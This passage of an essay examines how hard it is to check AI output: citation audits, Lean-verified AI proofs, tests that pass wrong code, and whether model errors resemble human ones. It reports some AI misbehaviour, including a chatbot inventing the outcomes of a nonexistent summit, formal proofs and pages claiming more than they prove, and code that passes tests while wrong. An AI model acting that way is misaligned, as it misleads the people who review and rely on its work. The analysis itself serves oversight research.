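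The scoring may exaggerate the problem. When a passage ended with a single citation, the researchers applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even though the citation may have belonged to only some of them. They also counted a claim as unsupported when the judging model was uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues made the task easier by giving 14 models the relevant sections of four clinical guidelines and asking for a verbatim quote after every claim. Eleven models attached accurate quotes to at least 90% of their claims, but the share of claims that the quotes fully supported ranged from 13% to 78%. GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, had the highest share, while the much newer Claude Opus 5 reached only 37%.

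Most of Opus 5's failures were partial. Its quotes supported at least some of the claim 98% of the time, but often left out a detail. When the researchers searched the sections Opus 5 had read for better quotes, they could fully support 85% of its claims. The full evidence was usually in those sections, but the reader would have had to look for what the quotes left out. None of these audits includes the latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

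### Weak, one-sided and missing sources

A source can support a claim and still be unreliable. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* classified the 3,081 links that Microsoft's Copilot gave in response to questions about dietary supplements. About 73% led to sources the paper called unverified, mostly unregulated medical sites such as blogs. A claim that a supplement works would pass a groundedness test if the cited source were a blog post recommending the supplement, because the post supports the claim.

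The choice of sources can also reflect a company's interests. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that 24.4% of citations from Wenxin, the AI search service of the Chinese company Baidu, went to sites that Baidu owns, 13.7 times the study's baseline. Services from ByteDance and Tencent also favored their owners' sites. Checking individual links would not reveal an argument that an answer left out. On debate questions in the *DeepTRACE* audit, GPT-5's deep research mode gave only one side 54.7% of the time, and Copilot's equivalent did so 94.8% of the time.

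Some AI answers give readers no sources to open. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,481 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results for medical questions. About 9% cited no sources, and citations were less common for longer, more complex and riskier questions.

### How often readers open the sources

Most people who see a citation don't open it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from a panel of users and found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system. On ChatGPT, they hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time. Satisfaction stayed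 high even for systems with less accurate references.

Low click rates are not always a problem, since someone looking up a film's release date has little reason to check. People also seem to open more sources when they are trying to answer a hard question correctly, as the group without confidence scores did in Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment. A professional who has to sign the result should check more than a casual user, but we can't tell how much more from these click rates.

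The number of citations may affect trust even when nobody opens them. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three academics evaluate answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators tended to treat length, formal structure and the number of references as signs of quality. Extra references made answers more credible to them, and denser text made them more satisfied, whether or not the sources were relevant.

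Some prompts in the last round were about things that didn't exist. Gemini wrote that an "AI & Democracy Summit" had taken place in Brussels and listed its outcomes. It gave credible references on related topics but none for the event. In another answer, it correctly stated that a supposed UNESCO charter did not exist but listed changes UNESCO had made in the same field. None of the evaluators objected to the speculation.

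Three evaluators are too few to estimate how common this behavior is, and the chatbots are old. The evaluators also didn't see the same answer with and without citations, so the study can't separate the effect of citations from that of length or fluent writing. The study is useful mainly because the evaluators were researchers who knew their job was to judge the answers and still relied on appearances.

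### Checking a report with 40 citations

Suppose a model writes a report that makes 40 claims, each with one citation. A program can test the links in seconds. If it takes 5 minutes to check whether a source supports its claim, as it may have for Fan's postgraduates, checking all 40 takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, while checking a random sample of 10 takes 50 minutes.

How much a clean sample proves depends on its size. If b of the 40 citations are bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is

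P(clean sample) = C(40 − b, n) / C(40, n)

where C(x, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from x. The table assumes that the reviewer recognizes every bad citation they check.

| Citations checked | Time | Chance of finding nothing if 1 is bad | If 4 are bad | If 8 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 min | 88% | 57% | 31% |
| 10 | 50 min | 75% | 30% | 8% |
| 20 | 100 min | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
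| 40 | 200 min | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a reviewer checks 10 of the 40 citations and finds none bad, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 10 of the 40 are bad. The sample is almost no evidence against a single bad citation, which might be the one that matters. But sampling is very good at detecting a report as poor as those in the audits. If sources support 60% of the claims, 16 citations are bad, and a sample of 10 would miss all of them only about once in 400 reports. On average it would include four bad citations. The reviewer would then expect about 12 more among the other 30, and would have to keep reading or reject the report. Sampling therefore saves the most time when the citations are good.

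The reviewer could instead check only the claims that the decision depends on. If there are eight, this takes 40 minutes and establishes whether the sources support those eight, but it reveals little about the other 32. Checking five of those at random brings the total to 65 minutes and gives some warning if the report is bad throughout.

The burden formula can be used to decide which claims are worth checking. Suppose 5% of the claims are false, checking detects 80% of false claims, and a repair takes 15 minutes. A 5-minute check is then worthwhile if missing the error would create more than 140 minutes of work. A wrong dose would easily exceed that threshold, while a wrong founding date in a company profile probably wouldn't.

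### When a citation saves time

For a reader who would check the claim anyway, a citation replaces a search with a shorter task, but if the citation fails, the reader has to do the search as well. Let a be the minutes needed to check the cited source, b the minutes needed to find evidence from scratch, and g the share of citations that support their claims. The average check takes a + (1 − g)·b minutes with a citation and b minutes without one, so citations save time only if

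g > a/b

Citations can help a reader who opens them even when many are flawed. If checking a cited source takes 5 minutes and searching for evidence takes 15, citations save time once more than a third of them support their claims. At the 39% support that Onweller and colleagues found for the lowest-scoring commercial model, the average check takes about 14 minutes instead of 15. At 77%, it takes about 8.5.

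Checking is also faster when the source is quicker to read. If a verbatim quote takes 1 minute to check and is sufficient 78% of the time, as with GPT-5 mini, the average checking time falls to about 4.3 minutes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues for designing research agents this way, with a link from every key claim to the specific evidence for it. A citation to a whole book is much less helpful to the reader and may also be less reliable. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of GPT-5's references to journal articles were fully verifiable, compared with only 36% of its references to books.

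If a citation persuades the reader not to check a claim, it lowers suspicion without making the claim easier to check. Suppose a reader would check half of the claims in a report without citations and detect 80% of the errors among them, so that 60% of all errors escape. If citations lead the same reader to check only a tenth of the claims, 92% of errors escape. The cited report would need about 35% fewer errors for the same number to escape.

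## Proofs and tests that replace reading

A citation can shorten a check, but someone still has to read the source and decide whether it supports the claim. For some kinds of work, a model can instead produce something that a program can check completely, so nobody has to follow the reasoning. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Software tests also let a program do the checking, but they give weaker evidence that the work is correct.

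### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file starts by stating the theorem in a formal language in which every term has an exact definition. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) gives a small example, the theorem that no rational number q satisfies q × q = 2. The proof assumes such a q exists and writes it as a fraction a/b. It then has to establish that a and b have no common factor, and in the example Lean marks that line as an error. The person or model writing the proof has to fix the line. The usual argument then shows that a and b would both have to be even, which contradicts the earlier step.

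Once the whole file compiles, Lean's kernel has checked every step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel is small enough for specialists to examine closely, and it checks every proof the same way, no matter who wrote it. It isn't infallible. Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through. Checking the proof with a second kernel written by other people guards against this.

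No kernel can check whether the statement is the one the author intended. If someone had typed "whole number" instead of "rational number" in the example, Lean would accept a proof of a much weaker theorem, because no whole number squares to 2 either. A file can also depend on an extra axiom that assumes the hard part.

The Xena Project recommends several tests before anyone trusts Lean code that an AI wrote. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied them to the 26 Lean files behind that website's pages, checking whether each file states what the page claims, compiles, uses only the stated axioms and passes a check by a second kernel. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files prove, which could be found only by comparing the pages with the files.

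### How quickly experts accepted an AI's proof

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), along with a Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether some setting of n on-off switches meets a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, so that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's paper describes an algorithm that takes roughly

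2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps. This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the hypothesis is false.

Some specialists accepted the result within two days. On October 27, Szeider reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly slower running time than the paper's. On October 28, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that it was "safe to assume" the hypothesis was false, though he had not verified the proof. By then two other researchers had posted simpler proofs. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another simplification.

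Checking by reading alone can take far longer. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that a serious error in László Babai's algorithm for comparing networks went unnoticed for 14 months until another mathematician found it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes spending many hours as a student checking every step of one proof, and giving up on fully understanding several famous ones. For those, Fortnow trusted their authors and other readers. Benjamin Friedman, who wrote the Proofs and Prompts essay, considers belief in a Lean-checked result an appeal to authority too. That is fair, but a person who relies on Lean has to trust only the kernel and a reading of the statement, which is much less.

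Novaknown describes what people still had to examine in the ETH proofs:

- Whether the formal statements match the papers. Anthropic had used AI models for this comparison, and when it wrote its paper it knew of no person who had checked the statement. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' statements, but did not compare them with the papers.
- Which kind of computer the running time refers to. Both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers give times for a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, another volunteer, reported on November 6 that he had closed this gap with checks that Claude agents helped to write.
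- Whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis is the textbook one, which Toledo notes is still a matter of reading.

OpenAI also recruited Ryan Williams of MIT to examine its proof, and Williams brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi. By late November they had not published a report, and Impagliazzo had told the journal *Science* that the result was "not 100% certain". Part of their task is to explain the proof to their field, which is valuable mathematical work but not part of the burden of oversight.

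A Lean proof also can't show whether a result is useful. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. The algorithm wouldn't help a company that wanted faster scheduling software, and the company would have to learn this from someone who had read the paper.

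### When the paper and the Lean file differ

For some results, people have to read only a few lines. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to produce a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns where a function tied to the prime numbers equals zero. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* works out what each clause excludes in the twenty or so lines that state the result. The line for the hypothesis itself comes from Lean's shared library, and other people had already examined it closely. The release added three lines on related functions. In two of them, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" would include actual zeros that the theorem is meant to leave out. Twenty lines are quick to read, but only someone who knows the subject well would notice such a change.

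Someone also has to check that the Lean file covers the paper's main result. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the Xena Project's post, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or one in eight, came with files that don't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never presented the Lean files as complete proofs.

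The written argument can differ from the Lean proof even when both reach the same theorem. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. An AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument wherever the original fails, and Lean will accept the new version if it is valid.

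Someone who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean proof and ignore the paper, but someone who wants to reuse a method from the paper has to check that method by reading. Bastounis and colleagues show that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. But their result is about texts in general, and doesn't prevent an expert from reading twenty lines correctly.

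### Tests sample a program's behavior

Most software comes with tests instead of proofs. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. It doesn't check other inputs, so code that fails on them can still pass.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes an incorrect program that passed the tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. The task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. The program, written by a model, also converted decimals to whole numbers, so it would turn 2.5 into 2. It passed because HumanEval's tests used only whole numbers. It failed on HumanEval+, an extended version with many more tests.

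Coding agents often keep trying until the tests pass. If a share p of a model's programs for some task are right, all of those pass, and a share f of the wrong ones pass too, then the share of passing programs that are wrong is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so retrying can't reduce the share. Across a whole set of tasks, retrying raises it. The model solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so the answers that pass later are more often wrong answers to hard tasks. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined.

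### Stronger models and the same tests

Stroebl and colleagues were also the first to report that how often fixed tests pass wrong code is closely tied to the accuracy of the model that wrote it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, October 2026) replicated this link and found that wrong programs from more accurate models were more likely to pass. Iyengar used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine which programs were correct. On HumanEval+, the false-acceptance rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+, which also consists of simple tasks. Three models had the same ordering on CodeContests, a set of competition problems for which Iyengar ran 80,403 programs.

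Stroebl's paper reports more false positives from weaker models, which need not contradict this, because it counts the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar counts the share of wrong programs that pass. The next table combines Iyengar's lowest and highest rates with invented accuracies of 10% and 90%.

| Model | Right, per 1,000 programs | Wrong | Wrong programs that pass | Wrong, as a share of passing programs |
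|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 100 | 900 | 14 | 12% |
| Stronger | 900 | 100 | 31 | 3.3% |

A person who receives only passing programs is much better off with the stronger model, but the tests catch only 69% of its errors, compared with 98.5% of the weaker model's. If the tests still caught 98.5%, fewer than 0.2% of the stronger model's passing programs would be wrong. A team that measured its tests on the weaker model and then switched to the stronger one would therefore get about twenty times as many bugs as it expected.

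A likely reason is that a weak model's wrong program tends to fail on almost any input, while a strong model's wrong program fails only on unusual ones. GPT-4o is far behind today's models, so their rates could be quite different.

When verifiers give a score, wrong answers from stronger models seem to pass more often because of where people set the passing mark. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which score answers, on mathematics problems. With a fixed mark, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from its 8-billion-parameter relative. Iyengar then reset the mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 still passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. Pass/fail tests have no mark to reset, so the team has to write more tests.

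### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

Code that works can still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 patches written by AI models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

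Maintainers also disagree with one another and with their own projects' past decisions. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem.

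The models had a single attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their patches after review. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the style problems. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports OpenAI's separate argument that flawed tests and leaked answers limit what the benchmark can measure. So the figure of one half is probably too high for current models. With the invented costs used earlier, it would have to fall below about 2.6% before a maintainer could merge passing patches unread, although style problems such as clumsy variable names do much less harm than bugs.

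### How much review machines can take over

A machine can do all the checking only if someone can write down exactly what counts as correct. Stroebl and colleagues cite proof checkers as verifiers that never pass a wrong answer, and note that most fields have nothing like them.

| Work | What a program can check | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof in Lean | Every step | Whether the statement and definitions are the intended ones |
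| Software with tests | Behavior on the tested inputs | Other inputs, effects on other code, readability |
| Cited report | Whether the links work | Whether the sources support the claims and are any good |
| Summary of a consultation | Format, and perhaps whether each drug named also appears in the transcript | Whether it is accurate and leaves out nothing important |

Nobody seems to have measured what share of all review hours such checks could replace. A complete Lean proof saves nearly all the review time for a mathematician who only needs to know that a theorem is true. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took only 17 hours to formalize and verify the Navier–Stokes result, so more theorems will probably come with such proofs. Tests spare a maintainer from reading patches that plainly fail, but someone still has to read the rest. A doctor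 checking a summary saves almost no time, because no formal statement defines a good summary, and most office work is closer to the doctor's than to the mathematician's.

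## Whether model errors resemble human errors

When no program can check the work, a person has to look for errors, which is easier if they know what kinds to expect. Payroll staff know that tired clerks swap digits, and editors know that writers misspell names. The optimistic argument's fourth premise is that this knowledge also applies to language models because their errors resemble people's.

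Errors can resemble each other in several ways. The table imagines a class of students and a model taking the same arithmetic exam.

| Resemblance | What it means in the exam | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Same items | The model misses the particular questions that most students miss | Correlation between people's and models' success rates, question by question |
| Same difficulties | Both do worse on long division than on addition | Correlation between their accuracy rates, topic by topic |
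| Same wrong answer | Both write 32 for 17 + 25 | Share of the model's errors that match people's most common error |
| Same reason | Both forgot to carry the 1 | Reconstructing the mistaken rule, or changing the question in a way that should prevent the mistake |

One kind of resemblance doesn't guarantee another. A model could also reach the students' wrong answer, 32, for a different reason, such as misreading 25 as 15. Each kind also helps a reviewer differently. If models and people fail on the same items or topics, the reviewer knows which parts to read most carefully. If they give the same wrong answers, one list of common mistakes covers both. If they fail for the same reason, the reviewer can also predict errors on new questions.

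### A card problem that most people get wrong

Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, tested whether errors become more humanlike as models improve. One of their examples is a puzzle about playing cards:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

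In unpublished data that the researchers cite, 60% of people endorsed the conclusion that Mary has an ace. That conclusion doesn't follow from the two statements, because both are also true if John has a queen, Mary has a jack and no ace, and Sally has a king.

The researchers explain the mistake with the erotetic theory of reasoning, which treats reasoning as a way of answering questions. People start with two alternatives in mind. When they learn about Sally's king, they keep the alternative that mentions a king and discard the other too early.

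The theory is precise enough to run as a program. Richardson and colleagues used it to generate 383 logic problems for which it predicts a particular fallacy. They dressed the problems up in 12 settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that models were unlikely to have seen them before. Then they asked 38 models what, if anything, followed from the premises, and used software to check whether each conclusion was valid. For each model they calculated

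Fallacy rate = wrong answers that match the predicted fallacy / all wrong answers

They compared this rate with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical orderings. Stronger models therefore tended to make a larger share of their errors in the way the theory predicts for people.

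A second experiment offers evidence about why the models make these errors. Reversing the order of the premises makes no logical difference, but it often helps people avoid the fallacy. It also turned 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies and 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's into correct answers, and the effect was statistically significant for most of the models. Some answers would probably have changed if the researchers had asked the original question again, so these percentages overstate the effect of order.

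The correlation of 0.36 between Arena score and the share of errors that were fallacies is modest. A straight-line fit explains about 13% of the variation in that share, and the 38 models amount to fewer than 38 independent tests because many are closely related models from the same companies. Arena score had no relationship with the share of correct answers, which averaged 41%, and the researchers did not find that fallacies made up a significantly larger share of all answers in stronger models. The correlation is therefore no evidence that stronger models reason worse.

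The theory has experimental support, so Richardson and colleagues reasonably assumed that people would make the errors it predicts, but they didn't test people on the 383 problems. By Arena scores from April 2025, the strongest models in the study were ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Today's models may get most of these problems right, and nobody has reported whether their remaining errors continue the trend.

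### The wrong answers that students choose

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compares model errors with real human errors. It uses 3,202 multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to reading comprehension, each answered by at least 50 students. Every question had one right option and three wrong ones. When a model chose a wrong option, the researchers checked whether it was the wrong option students chose most often. A model picking at random among the wrong options would match the students' most common error a third of the time.

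The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, chose the wrong answer most popular with students in 51.6% of its errors. The largest, with 72 billion, did so in 59.3%. Llama models showed a smaller rise, from 49.2% to 54.2%. In an example from the paper, 30%, 20% and 15% of students pick the three wrong options, so the most popular one accounts for 46% of the students' errors. If that example is typical, the models' errors fell on the most popular wrong answer at least as often as the students' errors did.

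The evidence that the resemblance grows with model size is less convincing than the evidence for the resemblance itself. The larger model got far fewer questions wrong, and those it still missed may be the ones with the most tempting wrong option. Liu and colleagues consider the small and large models similar in this respect. The resemblance also depends on the test method. When the models scored each option without seeing the others, the match fell to 39.0% for the smallest Qwen and 42.6% for the largest, not far above chance.

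For a reviewer, the counts are more informative than the percentages:

| Model | Errors on 3,202 questions | Students' favorite wrong answer | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1,781 | 919 | 862 |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters | 435 | 258 | 177 |

Both kinds of error became much rarer. A list of common student mistakes would cover a slightly larger share of the big model's errors, but 177 of its errors still weren't the most common student mistake.

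### Rebuilding errors as small programs

People and models can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct those reasons using ARC, a set of puzzles about colored grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

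In one puzzle, the rule is to color the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most common wrong answer from people matches a different rule, which is to color the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but fails on the third, so people seem to have settled on it before checking all the examples.

LeGris and colleagues automated this kind of diagnosis:

1. They started with a short program that carries out the correct rule.
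2. They showed a language model the program and a wrong answer, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that answer.
3. They ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing a cell or two of difference on larger grids.

The reconstruction worked for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the errors from two open models, one of which was run at three levels of reasoning effort. In the reconstructed programs, both people and models tended to use rules simpler than the correct one, and their most common mistake was relying on the wrong feature, such as position instead of frequency.

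The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors using the operations in the programs. For model settings less accurate than people, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Qwen3.5-27B solved 81% of the puzzles and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort solved 72%, compared with 60% for people. For these two, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.63, which wasn't reliably above chance. At that level, a classifier given one human and one machine error on the same puzzle would pick out the machine's about six times in ten.

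This suggests that stronger models make errors for more humanlike reasons, but the test was coarse. The classifiers used simple counts of operations, and better ones might find differences that these missed. The comparison also covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and every model setting had made errors. The method leaves out the half of errors that no small edit could reproduce, and these may be stranger than the rest. The researchers had already removed answers with only one or two wrong cells because they wanted to study mistaken rules, not careless slips, though a reviewer has to catch slips as well.

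People and models also tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between their success rates on each puzzle was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. The ARC puzzles that people find hard would therefore be a poor guide to where a model will fail, even if the model's mistakes, once found, resemble human ones.

### Resemblance that peaks at middling strength

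Two studies of language and everyday reasoning seem to contradict the idea that stronger models err more like people. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of confusing sentence. One sentence was "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and the question was whether the man hunted the deer. The expected answer is no, because "the deer" is the subject of "ran", but most readers first take it as the object of "hunted". Each confusing sentence had a clearer counterpart, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted."

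People do worse on the confusing version of a sentence than on the other version. Models generally showed the same gap only if they were neither too weak nor too strong, because weak models did badly on both versions and strong ones did well on both. GPT-5, for example, answered every question correctly for sentences like "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", so there was no gap to compare with the human one.

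As open models grew, however, their ranking of the seven structures from easiest to hardest came closer to the human ranking, and OpenAI's o4-mini reached a correlation of 0.93 with it. With only seven structures to rank, this is suggestive at best. People also saw one word at a time, for less than half a second each, while the models had the whole sentence. Results depended heavily on reasoning effort. GPT-5 scored 46.8% on the sentences that mislead the reader partway through, such as the one about the deer, but its scores with more reasoning averaged about 88%.

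Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found a similar peak in questions about everyday cause and effect, which they put to 142 people and 46 models. In one question, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the respondent must say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove. When the question was about coffee instead, 79% of people answered correctly, but when it was about stew, fewer than 1% did.

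People averaged 71% overall. Gemma 4 12B resembled them most, and its results across question categories had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, but it averaged only 61%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% and resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models for the cause of their resemblance to people. When they switched off components that respond to a scenario's particulars, such as whether it mentions a painting or a city, the resemblance fell sharply. Switching off components that respond to the abstract relation, such as "north of", had much less effect. They concluded that both models and people rely heavily on matching familiar patterns. The conclusion about people is indirect, because researchers can't switch off the equivalent parts of a person.

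These results are compatible with those on logic problems and ARC puzzles, because the studies measured different things. Richardson and LeGris measured only how humanlike the wrong answers were. Amouyal and Studdiford compared performance on all the questions, so a model that stops making human mistakes stops resembling people, whatever its few remaining errors look like. A reviewer has to deal with those remaining errors, so the studies of wrong answers are more relevant to the work of oversight, but they used older or smaller models than the other studies.

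### Forgetting different things

The resemblance between model and human errors largely disappears in memory tasks. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, people could repeat a list of about seven digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. The models were nearly perfect on all ten tasks, so they made few errors to compare with people's.

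When told to imitate a person with limited memory, the models made different errors from people. On the digit task, 87% of the models' wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models typically changed one or two digits in the middle of the list, which people rarely do.

By these figures, an office that checked account numbers by counting the digits would catch 45% of the human errors but only 13% of the models'. The example shows how a safeguard suited to human errors can miss most of another system's. It isn't an estimate for real work, because the models were acting out forgetfulness and would normally have copied the number correctly.

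### Easy questions that models get wrong

Schneier and Sanders argue that model mistakes can turn up anywhere. If so, some should fall on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on such questions. Its 544 prompts include counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture and naming the colors of letters in a neon sign. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. At least three out of four people had solved each original, typically in about a minute.

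The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also asked how often a model would get a whole family of four prompts right, with four tries at each prompt. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

Across 19 categories of question, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models (the rank correlation between their accuracy rates was −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest categories. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception.

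The exam's design exaggerates this contrast. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if it looked easy for a person and at least one model in a panel had failed it, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. The human and model accuracy rates behind the −0.64 also come from different sets of prompts. But the weakness in vision also appears in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), where three people averaged 96.1% on a set of visual tasks and GPT-5.5, the best of six models from the first half of 2026, solved 10.6%.

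The results support Schneier and Sanders only in part. Nearly three quarters of the model errors involved images, so they weren't spread evenly across subjects. A reviewer can learn that models misread pictures, just as an editor learns that writers misspell names, but the reviewer has to learn this about models specifically. Errors within a subject were much harder to predict. Among the 12 best models, when a family of four prompts contained any failure, there was usually only one, and failing one prompt barely predicted failing another. A manager who sees a new employee count the mugs correctly in three pictures can reasonably trust the fourth count, but has less reason to trust a model with the same record.

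Some of the models' errors looked quite human. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle without noticing a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Three out of four people also accepted a false premise, naming a real treaty when a question referred to an event that had never happened.

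### Errors that change from one run to the next

A clerk who always applies last year's tax rate makes a systematic error, and a colleague who learns of it can find every case. A clerk who occasionally hits the wrong key makes a random one. Anthropic's "hot mess" study, published in 2026, applied this distinction to models by running them repeatedly on the same task. It split their error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes between runs, and defined

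Incoherence = variance / total error

Models were more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning or acting. The effect of model size depended on the task, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. If this holds for current agents, their errors on long tasks will be less like the consistent mistakes of a misinformed person and more like random slips, though a slip could be a bad decision halfway through a project.

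Kelly and colleagues found that, on short questions, about half of the shortfall in their family scores came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest from prompts that it failed only sometimes. People aren't perfectly consistent either. When Studdiford and Lupyan repeated questions that people had got wrong, the correlation between people's accuracy on the two occasions was 0.60.

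Random errors make a model's track record less useful, since a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. But comparing answers from repeated runs can reveal these errors, which helps oversight. Repeated runs take little compute for a short question but a lot for a long agent task, where incoherence was highest.

### Where knowledge of human error applies

The fourth premise holds best for verbal questions with short answers, where models often give the same wrong answer as people. On exam questions, the wrong answer students chose most often accounted for about half or more of the models' errors when the models could see all the options. There is also fair evidence from logic problems and ARC puzzles that models and people sometimes go wrong for the same reason, and that this becomes more common as models improve. That evidence comes from models well behind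 the current leaders.

The premise that model errors resemble human errors fails for images and for recalling information in the model's input. The low correlation on ARC puzzles also makes it a weak guide to which items to check, and there is no evidence on whether it holds for long documents. A doctor writing up a consultation may leave out a symptom because they forgot it, but a model with the full transcript is less likely to forget. If its summary omits the symptom, the cause is probably something else, such as poor judgment about what matters. Doctors who check for the details a tired colleague would forget may be looking for the wrong ones.

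Even when model errors resemble human errors, the resemblance can help or hinder review. A list of common mistakes should raise the detection rate, d, but a reviewer without one may find a humanlike mistake convincing. If reviewers accepted the conclusion about Mary's ace as often as the people in the unpublished data, they would catch the error only 40% of the time.

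## Whether existing review practice catches model errors

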